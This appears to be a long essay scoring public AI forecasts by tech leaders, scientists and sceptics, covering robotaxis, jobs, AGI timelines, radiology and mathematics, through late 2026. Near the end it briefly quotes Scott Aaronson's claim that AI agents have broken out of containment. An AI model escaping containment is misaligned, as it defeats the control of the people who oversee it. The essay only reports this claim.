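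Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020. It began carrying passengers in June 2025, in Austin, with 10 to 12 cars and an employee on board as a safety monitor. The company's count of miles driven without a monitor starts on 22 January 2026, about five years after Musk's deadline. On 2 December 2026 the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Texas alone had 1,507 registered in November, though registered cars may not be carrying passengers yet, as IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) points out. Even 1,507 is only about 0.15% of a million.

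Musk is slowly delivering the robotaxis he predicted. Tesla's fleet is growing much faster than the fleet of its main rival, Waymo, did at the same stage, and in November Tesla passed Waymo in the number of driverless vehicles registered in Texas. Musk had already declared victory in October, after a week in which Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's. Nationwide, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

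Two more of Elon Musk's deadlines expire at the end of December 2026. In April 2025 he predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026. In January 2026 he expected Tesla's driverless cars to be in "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year. By November they were in eight, all in Texas and Florida.

Musk has done better with dates that were only weeks or months away. He said in January 2025 that the Austin service would start in June without supervision. It started that month, but with supervision. That June he said a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home on the 28th, and one did. He expected production of the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, to begin in April 2026, and it did, though very slowly. However, these were promises about his own factory and staff, and he could see most of the work by the time he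 spoke.

Musk's car forecasts are the longest test of his forecasting, but he has unusual control over their subject and an unusual stake in it. AI in general depends less on him, so his forecasts about it may not be five years late too. His habit of setting each new deadline about as far away as the last one does carry over.

### Altman on agents, jobs and superintelligence

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" during the year and have a real effect on what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps instead of answering one question at a time. Marginal Revolution's *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025) reprints the passage.

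The AI Forecast Ledger grades this as a miss. The sentence was not a firm forecast, because he used the word "may". Its first half was nearly impossible to get wrong, since it required only that some company use an AI agent for real work in 2025, and some did. He was wrong about the second half. By the turn of the year, coding agents were changing the output of a few AI companies, and an engineer at Anthropic put the AI-written share of its code near 100%, but most other companies had seen no such change. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 at 5.7%, more than most forecasters had expected.

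In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman said he had expected the software industry to be upended soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. According to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he now thinks he underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. Companies did not change how they buy software or organise work as fast as the models improved. As an example, he said he still opens emails, copies and pastes text and keeps a to-do list by hand, as he has for twenty years, even though he has Codex, OpenAI's agent.

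He also changed his mind about jobs. In March 2026 he still described the threat to traditional employment as real, but complained that nearly every company making layoffs was "blaming AI, whether or not it really is about AI" (Fortune, 2026). By June he was "delighted to be wrong" about one of his biggest fears, because people had turned out to be harder to replace than he expected (Schwartz, 2026).

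He says he made the opposite mistake about AI's capabilities, underestimating how quickly they would improve. About a week after the Senra interview, he told TIME that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on "a short-term trajectory to superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any person), but that he now thinks it may happen.

Marcus calls the remark a whopper, because thirteen months earlier Altman had said that GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since a model could match someone with a PhD and still be far short of superintelligence. Altman's January 2025 essay is harder to reconcile with the remark. In it he wrote that OpenAI was already turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", and that he was confident others would come to agree within a few years. Nobody recorded a probability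 from him in September 2025, so the caution he remembers can't be scored. Recalling that caution also makes his new view sound more impressive, since a reluctant convert is more persuasive than a longtime believer.

One of Altman's forecasts from September 2025 did come true, though it was vague. He said that models developed as soon as 2026 could be "quite surprising", according to Fortune (2025). The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had not expected AI to reach that level until around 2030, more than three years later.

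In the same interview, Altman said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks in the "not very distant future". He gave no date, so no one can judge whether the prediction was right.

### Amodei on entry-level jobs

Amodei's second most quoted forecast, after the one about code, is that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He made it to the news site Axios in May 2025, so the window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030.

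The first part is hard to score because "could" allows for it not happening and "up to half" covers every number from none to half. The unemployment figure is easier to test, and so far the forecast is far off. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so reaching even 10% would take around 10 million more unemployed.

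Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. If Altman is right that companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, AI caused fewer layoffs than that. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which is more than the number of layoffs attributed to AI.

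But layoffs are a poor measure of what Amodei was worried about. A company that stops hiring graduates lays nobody off, and a graduate who can't find an office job may work in a café and never appear in the unemployment figures. In a working paper cited in OpenAI's (2025) plan for training workers, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found some evidence that AI was reducing employment among people early in their careers. HRD America reports that hiring had stalled by November 2026 and that payrolls fell by 6,000. Stalled hiring has many possible causes, and one working paper can't establish that half of entry-level office jobs will go. Still, the forecast about entry-level work has better support than the one about unemployment, and both have more than three years to run.

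Fortune describes Amodei as believing that AI will beat people "in almost everything" by 2027. That is the early end of the range he gave at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said two to four years, meaning March 2027 to March 2029. Marking him wrong on 1 January 2028 would therefore judge him by Fortune's summary instead of his own range.

### Hassabis and Legg on AGI

Legg's forecast is the oldest. The blogger Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (December 2009) that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% confidence interval from 2018 to 2036. On the last day of 2011, Legg wrote that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged. He gave it as a log-normal distribution with a mode (the most likely year) of 2025 and a mean (the average year, weighted by probability) of 2028. This distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of late dates.

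The median, the year with even odds on each side, falls between the mode and the mean. For a log-normal curve, it is the cube root of (mode × mean × mean), with each measured in years from the curve's starting point. From the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean is 16, so the median is the cube root of 13 × 16 × 16, or about 14.9 years. That puts Legg's even odds at about the end of 2026, with a chance of around 57% by the start of 2028.

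In interviews, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has rounded his forecast to a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* reports that he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he was keeping to that forecast. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave 50% again in December 2025. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. He has kept to a date near 2028 for 17 years, although many researchers once thought the idea absurd and some executives have since thought it slow.

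Legg's predicted date has changed less than his description of what he is predicting. In 2009 and 2011 he predicted human-level AI. He now separates minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which could do everything people can do with their minds, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In December 2025 he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so around 2031 to 2034. His old posts don't make clear which kind he meant by "human-level". If he meant full AGI, he has pushed his date back by several years without appearing to. If he meant minimal AGI, his prediction may turn out to be remarkably accurate.

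Two steps that Legg expected on the way to AGI came at least two years late, though AGI itself now looks to be roughly on his schedule. He expected computers capable of 10^18 calculations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but no supercomputer passed that mark on the standard ranking until 2022. At the end of 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned from data. By the end of 2019, separate systems could do most of these things, but no single system could. DeepMind's Gato, which captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm, came out in 2022.

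Hassabis has been less consistent and, until recently, more cautious. In 2025 he forecast AGI in five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035, which The AI Forecast Ledger lists as pending. He uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Legg's dates for full AGI fall within Hassabis's range, so the two founders of the same laboratory did not disagree, although readers who saw "AGI by 2028" from one and "AGI in five to ten years" from the other would have thought they did.

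By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to the Free Press Journal. His case is a better example of caution than Altman's because Hassabis's earlier forecast is on record. By his current estimate, the near end of his 2025 range was one or two years too late and the far end about six. It is not yet known which of his two forecasts is closer.

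### Does "six months" mean six to 18?

Todd's rule of thumb implies that the real wait is one to three times as long as a company leader predicts. The table applies this to the predictions above that are specific enough. For events that haven't happened yet, it counts the time up to December 2026.

| Prediction | Stated wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, agents change companies' output | 12 months | At most 20 months at AI companies | At most 1.7 |
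| Amodei, AI writes 90% of code, counting only Anthropic's | 6 months | About 18 months | 3 |
| Musk, AI smarter than any one human | 20 months | More than 32 months | More than 1.6 |
| Musk, first Tesla robotaxis with no monitor on board | 20 months | 81 months | 4 |
| Musk, a million robotaxis | 20 months | More than 92 months | More than 4.6 |

If the predictions are read in the speakers' favour, the rule holds for the first two rows, though only barely for the second. It fails for driverless cars, and the third row is still undecided.

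Todd's upper limit also has a problem, because he looked at only 18 months of progress. If a leader's six-month forecast was made at the start of that period and came true within it, it can't have taken more than 18 months. Predictions that will take three years or never come true don't lengthen the average, so the rule's upper limit partly reflects the length of the period he studied. Anyone applying the same method to Musk's car forecasts in late 2020 would have had nothing to measure.

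It would be safer to treat a leader's date as the earliest plausible one, and to use the factor of three as a guess about software that already partly works when the leader speaks, as in Amodei's forecast about code. A short deadline for something the company is already building can even be exact, as with Tesla's Austin launch. Some forecasts do better than the rule implies. The clearest success by a current or former company leader is Eric Schmidt's forecast about open mathematics problems, which came true within about a year.

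### Why jobs lag behind abilities

Altman's two interviews of late summer 2026 are consistent if AI's abilities and its economic effects are considered separately. He underestimated how quickly the models would improve and overestimated how quickly companies would change.

A prediction about what AI can do comes true when a model can do the task. A prediction about job losses also depends on someone turning the model into a product, a company buying it, managers handing over the work and its data, and employees changing their routines. The company must then choose to employ fewer people rather than have the same people do more. AI executives know a good deal about what models can do, but they have no special insight into the other steps, which happen inside other companies.

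Some economic effects have come quickly. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had an annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, earlier than superforecasters expected. Revenue rises as soon as companies buy the product, but effects on productivity come later, and effects on employment later still. Marcus quotes an August 2026 Bloomberg report that described the San Francisco Fed's updated estimates of US productivity as "not pretty".

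Todd's rule of discounting an executive's date for a new model by a factor of two or three shouldn't be applied to these claims about job losses, because too few of them have come due to estimate a similar factor. Altman gave no date for the upheaval he expected in software after GPT-4, and more than three years have passed. If he meant within a year, his forecast is already outside the rule's range. The record supports only the conclusion that job losses take longer than predicted.

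### Do the errors suit the speakers?

If company leaders' errors follow their interests, as Marcus charges in Musk's case, most of their wrong predictions should give dates that are too early. All the dated misses by Musk, Altman and Amodei did. The timing of Musk's boldest claims also fits. When he promised investors a million robotaxis in April 2019, Tesla's shares had fallen 21% that year. When he moved his forecast for superhuman AI from 2029 to 2025, xAI was looking for billions of dollars. Morris noticed a similar pattern outside AI in Musk's Mars flight, first set for 2024, and the Cybertruck, which came out more than two years late.

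Enthusiasm would produce the same errors, though. People who start AI companies mostly do so because they expect AI to be important soon. Legg made his forecast by December 2009, before DeepMind was founded in 2010, so he can't have chosen the predicted date to help sell the company. For the other leaders, it is much harder to tell whether the belief or the financial interest came first.

The need to raise money may still lead company leaders to predict earlier dates. Musk, Altman and Amodei all made their failed forecasts while running companies that needed large sums from outside investors. Hassabis and Legg work for Google, which can pay for research out of its advertising profits, and they gave later dates for the strongest kind of AGI. Five people are too few to prove a link, and Hassabis has since moved closer to his rivals' dates with no obvious change in how his work is funded.

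Forecasts about jobs are harder to attribute to self-interest. Telling the public that your product may destroy half of all entry-level office work invites regulation and hostility, but it could also be advertising, because it tells employers that the product is powerful enough to replace staff. Altman's retreat in 2026 is just as ambiguous. He may have been responding to the employment figures, but he was also facing a public backlash. According to the headline of Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he regretted making the technology seem "scary". If alarming and reassuring forecasts both count as self-interest, then self-interest can't be used to predict which kind a leader will make.

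Financial interests can also encourage leaders to make accurate predictions, or at least to deliver what they predict. The $1 trillion pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 includes a target of a million robotaxis in operation, which he can't meet just by announcing them. But he also gains when the share price rises, and an announcement alone can raise it.

In 2019 CBS News put one of Musk's dates for self-driving cars in a headline. In February 2023 a group of investors sued Tesla, accusing it of making misleading statements about when its cars would drive themselves. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024, agreeing with Tesla's lawyers that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery", the legal term for optimism too vague to rely on.

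## Predictions by famous scientists

The best-known early predictions about AI came from university scientists, decades before there was much of an AI industry to invest in. These predictions missed by even more than those of company leaders, whose dates come too early, perhaps because they have money to raise.

### The founders of the field

On 14 November 1957, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). According to AGIRecord, an archive of 34 AI predictions, the best chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, about 40 years after the talk.

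The chess prediction was well made, with a specific outcome, a date and an exception, but people read too much into it. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a history of the field in which young researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would have found the core of human thought. Deep Blue eventually beat the world chess champion, but it could do almost nothing besides play chess.

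Simon also said that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord dates this to 1965 and Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, but the prediction was wrong on either date. In the same passage, Simon said people would still have jobs because employers would give machines the tasks at which they had the greatest relative advantage. He expected people to keep work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that he meant anything like human-level AI. This is only a partial defence, because Simon distinguished what machines could do from what people would be paid to do, and he still said machines could do "any work".

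The most quoted failed prediction of the period may never have been made. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article, quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, was "three to eight years" away. Minsky denied having said it, and later called the quotation "made up". There is good reason to believe him. Darrach describes watching a robot roll down a corridor and push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, a scientist who worked on it, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

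AGIRecord counts the Life quotation as a miss without mentioning the denial. It would be better to score a prediction that Minsky published himself in 1967, that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". That was also wrong. By 1982, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he was calling the problem one of the hardest science had ever taken on. Minsky's own memory isn't reliable evidence either. He recalled thinking at the time of the Life article that AI might take anywhere from four to 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him saying so is from 1981, after the Life quotation's deadline had passed.

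In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start designing better machines in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years. That date was 16 years later than his 1962 guess, and giving a range did little to make the prediction more accurate.

The famous scientists were also more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists, the largest group, 42%, correctly thought that human-level AI was more than 50 years away.

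### Do experts do better than anyone else?

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined whether these failures were typical, using a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The pattern held for experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed. A date about twenty years away is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough away that the predictor won't soon be held to it.

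With dates beyond 2100 excluded, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. Knowing the field didn't bring experts any closer to agreement, as it should have if they had known something useful about the date. People often cite this result as proof that experts are no more accurate than anyone else, but that goes slightly beyond the evidence. Two groups can be equally scattered around different dates, and in 2014 nobody could say which group was centred nearer the truth because human-level AI hadn't arrived.

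Armstrong and colleagues also studied some predictions in detail, including one by the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. The organisers, who included Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judge that a careful reader in 1955 would have found this the most reliable estimate available, but it was far too optimistic. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, correctly predicted that the optimism would fade because computers would struggle with the ambiguity of ordinary language. He went too far, however, in suggesting that digital computers were close to their limit.

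The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a more encouraging record. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded. Counting anything that had happened by 2011, the volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true, which is impressive for such specific claims. In his own reviews, Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. He was good at extending trends in computing but bad at recognizing his mistakes, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that people should trust his model more than his judgment.

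They blame the poor record partly on the lack of feedback. They also distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people can often predict, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, since nobody in 2014 could sensibly have said when someone would prove it.

### "People should stop training radiologists now"

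Hinton made his most famous prediction in November 2016, at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years, because it would learn from far more scans than any doctor could. The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

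The looser deadline ran out in November 2026. AGIRecord, which counts the prediction as a miss, uses the five-year one.

Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that nobody on the stage objected, although Bengio was one of the other speakers. Gans himself found the argument compelling. He now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on hospitals, insurers, regulators and radiologists' daily work, and he was not an expert on any of those.

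### Reading the images

If "do better" means beating radiologists at spotting one disease in a test, Hinton's prediction came true almost immediately. In 2017, a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology programs, and some could beat radiologists in tests on hundreds of diseases.

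Using the programs in working hospitals was harder. Most look for one finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of the programs were for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans done in American hospitals. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a program is used on scans from another hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

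Hinton's reasoning about experience was also incomplete. A program can study more scans than a doctor only if enough scans with confirmed diagnoses exist, and for rarer conditions they often don't.

People who knew radiology had seen something like this before. By 2010, software was helping doctors read about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists using the software's prompts caught about half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without the software caught 68%. Many of those using the prompts seem to have taken the lack of one as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

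Hinton was wrong about reading scans in general in 2021, and still wrong in 2025. The ten-year deadline is a closer call. In September 2026 the journal *Science* published a general-purpose system for reading medical images from Alibaba's research academy. The headline of Sina's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) calls it the world's first at expert level and also says "Hinton was wrong", although the system is the best evidence yet that he was nearly right. Expert level still isn't better than experts, and a published system is a long way from one that hospitals rely on. But on this part of the prediction, it now seems fairer to call him a few years early than wrong.

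### Doing the job

The record on employment is much clearer. In 2025, American diagnostic radiology programs offered a record 1,208 training places, and vacancy rates were also at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic has risen 55% since Hinton's prediction, to more than 400. *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026) puts the rise in demand since the prediction at 26%.

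Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts Hinton's prediction with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners, but Hinton was talking about radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images. The shortage still suggests that hospitals want more scans, which is a large part of why radiologists are busy.

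Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the interpreting and the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, hospitals would need 64% as many radiologists for the same number of scans, and it would take 56% more scans to keep them all employed. American use of imaging has grown by that much before, rising 60% per insured patient between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals were replacing film with digital images and getting results much faster.

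The 36% may be too low for the profession as a whole. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans, and that AI threatens them far more than it does hospital staff.

Some managers would like to test this. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disagrees. His hospitals would save money if he were right. But regulators hold software that works without a doctor to much stricter standards, and some malpractice insurers won't cover it, so for now a hospital that replaced radiologists with AI would bear the risk itself.

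Better image reading by AI may even be a reason to keep training radiologists. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) argues that people can safely hand a task to a machine only if they understand the task well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

### Hinton's account of the error

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said that he had meant only image analysis but hadn't made that clear, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

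That description is fair for image analysis, but it doesn't justify his advice. Expecting software to take over a third of a job is no reason to tell people to stop training for it, and the coyote in his comparison was the radiologist, not the scan. He was also wrong about whether the number of radiologists would rise or fall.

He also gave Lohr a new prediction, that in a few years "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would do most interpretation of medical images. This prediction is much safer because it has no firm date and does not include the claim that AI will do better alone.

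Armstrong and colleagues advise scorers to grade what a person said at the time and ignore later clarifications. This counts against Hinton because his later clarifications are excluded, but it also protects him from being graded on inaccurate accounts of his prediction. For example, AuntMinnie wrongly reported in *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* that he had predicted AI would do everything radiologists do.

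### What Hinton, Bengio and Russell predict now

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Two days after that interview appeared, he put it at 5 to 20 years on Twitter, "but without much confidence". If the shorter estimate is nearer the truth, his two best-known errors were overestimating how soon AI would replace radiologists and underestimating how fast AI in general would improve. Altman made the same pair of mistakes. The underestimate counts against the idea that Hinton simply exaggerates, and the two errors together suggest that his forecasts of what AI can do deserve more weight than his forecasts of what employers will do about it.

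Bengio's 2023 range was also 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence, or roughly 2028 to 2043. It is too early to grade, but if Musk is right that AI will "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, the range starts too late. The two scientists' agreement is hard to treat as independent confirmation, since they are old colleagues who had watched the same systems improve.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, is more careful about dates. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he describes telling a private meeting at Davos that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. A newspaper soon wrote of robots overrunning the human race "within a generation". His own estimate was about eighty years, so unless such AI arrives early, no one will be able to prove him wrong this century.

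The risk estimates have changed less than the arguments for them. Hinton now calls numbers like his own 10% to 20% a wild guess. Bengio based his argument to the UN Security Council on events, which are easier to check than a probability of extinction.

Hinton's warning of a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027 is the most useful of his current statements for judging his accuracy. But he gave no probability, so we would learn almost nothing if no such incident occurred by the end of 2027. A reporter could fix this by asking him for a probability.

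Hinton's radiology prediction was badly wrong about how hospitals would respond to a technology, but that is weak evidence about whether people can control AI that is smarter than they are. Critics already use the prediction to dismiss warnings about AI, and *The "Godfather of AI" Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) presents it as a lesson for people who fear AI. His overconfidence is more relevant to those warnings. He called a false claim "completely obvious" on a stage full of experts, and none of them corrected him.

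### What a great achievement shows

There is a decent case for trusting people like Hinton. Anyone who spends a career on a new method is predicting that it will work, and his prediction was unpopular. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had serious limits, and research money for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing. The proofs were correct, but Hinton rejected the conclusion many people drew from them, that neural networks were a dead end, and that forecast turned out to be badly wrong.

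Many scientists spend their careers on unfashionable ideas, and we mostly hear about the ones whose ideas worked. Simon, Newell and Minsky also won the Turing Award, for an approach that never produced the general intelligence they expected. A scientist can also be right that an idea will work without knowing when. Hinton waited decades for neural networks to succeed, which is good evidence of persistence but not much evidence that he can predict whether an advance will take five years or fifteen.

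His expertise also has limits. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert, told The Pennsylvania Gazette that the people predicting the end of his profession "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

Armstrong and colleagues warn about the halo effect, the tendency to assume that a person who is brilliant at one thing is good at others. They suggest imagining that someone else made the prediction, such as the investor Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury, and checking whether it still sounds convincing. If people had applied this test to Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would probably have asked what radiologists do. The Mayo Clinic's radiologists, who knew what the job involved, took his prediction about AI reading images seriously. They set up an AI team, which had 40 people by 2025, and kept hiring radiologists.

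## Predictions by well-known sceptics

Critics of AI hype often bring up Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiologists. People seem to check the critics' own predictions less often, perhaps because it isn't news when something fails to happen.

Sceptics have made predictions about what AI will be unable to do, either soon or ever, how quickly people will adopt it, and whether the companies selling it will make money. Their predictions of slow adoption have held up best. Those about AI's limits have mostly failed, some within a year.

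### Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus has tried for years to get Elon Musk to bet on his AGI forecasts. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk's forecast of AGI by 2029 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In April 2024, after Musk moved his date up to the end of 2025, the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise Marcus's $1 million bet to $10 million. Marcus told Musk of the offer in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Marcus would have won if Musk had accepted.

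Marcus deserves credit for offering money, which few critics or optimists do. But Musk's date was so early that most AI researchers would have bet against it too, and someone who rejects every early date will be right each time until one comes true. Marcus's 2022 offer was braver, because it concerned 2029, which is three years away and no longer looks absurd.

At the end of 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists the tasks. They include following the plot of a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing obituaries as good as the New York Times's without inventing facts, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing legal briefs with no made-up cases. Two others are writing 10,000 lines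 of bug-free code for a non-expert and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last three are producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help.

Brundage pays $20,000 if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if he loses. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he is more than 91% (20/22) sure of winning. Marcus should take it if he sees even a 10% chance that AI will fall short, so we can infer little about his confidence from his taking it. In an early copy of the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, the 54 participants collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

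The threshold also helps Marcus, who wins if AI fails three of the ten tasks. He could therefore win even if AI did everything except the books, screenplays and discoveries. One reader commented at the time that those three demand more than AGI and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

In September 2026 Marcus, one of the bettors, wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried it. His estimate looks too low, especially for the proof task. After other mathematicians questioned that task, Marcus and Brundage softened it to 20 papers that rely only on results already in computer-checked libraries. AI systems now produce original proofs and check them in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics,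 so translating other people's proofs is probably within reach.

### "Pure fantasy"

Marcus's worst reported miss is also about mathematics. In July 2025, on the podcast Moonshots, Eric Schmidt said it was "likely, in my opinion" that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year. He reasoned that mathematics and programming use much smaller languages than human speech, and that a system can practise them without data from the physical world, so more electricity makes it more skilled. Todd reports that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast from that month "pure fantasy" but doesn't quote the exact words Marcus was answering.

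In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. By 21 July, a few days after Schmidt's year ended, AI had also settled the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, according to Fortune (2026). In September, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million reward, though formal validation could take several years. Scientific American ran a feature that month called *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026).

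Schmidt's forecast was right if a world-class mathematician is someone who solves problems that defeated the best people in the field, but it is harder to grade if the job includes deciding which problems are worth solving. Either way, Marcus was badly wrong to call it "pure fantasy". AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 also predicted much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, but most of them didn't ridicule Schmidt for his forecast.

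Schmidt predicted what AI could do more accurately than Marcus did, but his record is less impressive once his other forecasts are included. In April 2025 he predicted that AI agents would replace most programmers within a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. That did not happen. Goldman's count of layoffs attributed to AI covers every occupation and is still far smaller than the number of American programmers. By July 2025 Schmidt was saying that AI would replace only junior programmers at first. In December he said that "many people believe" AI mathematicians would arrive in the next year, according to The Harvard Crimson (2025). That statement extended his own earlier forecast by five months and attributed it to others.

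*Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) responds to OpenAI's mass release of mathematical results in October 2026. In it, Marcus writes that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might just be a clever use of Lean in a subject where computers can check every answer. He does not dismiss the achievement, but he complains that OpenAI has disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate. The complaint is reasonable, because nobody outside the company can tell how far the ability extends without that information.

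In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) accuses doubters of playing a "neverending shell game" in which each new achievement turns out not to have been the important one. He writes that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems, and he thinks both have now happened. The charge fits some of Marcus's remarks better than others. Marcus's list of ten tasks has not changed since 2024, except that the mathematics task was softened, so he cannot easily change the standard for those predictions.

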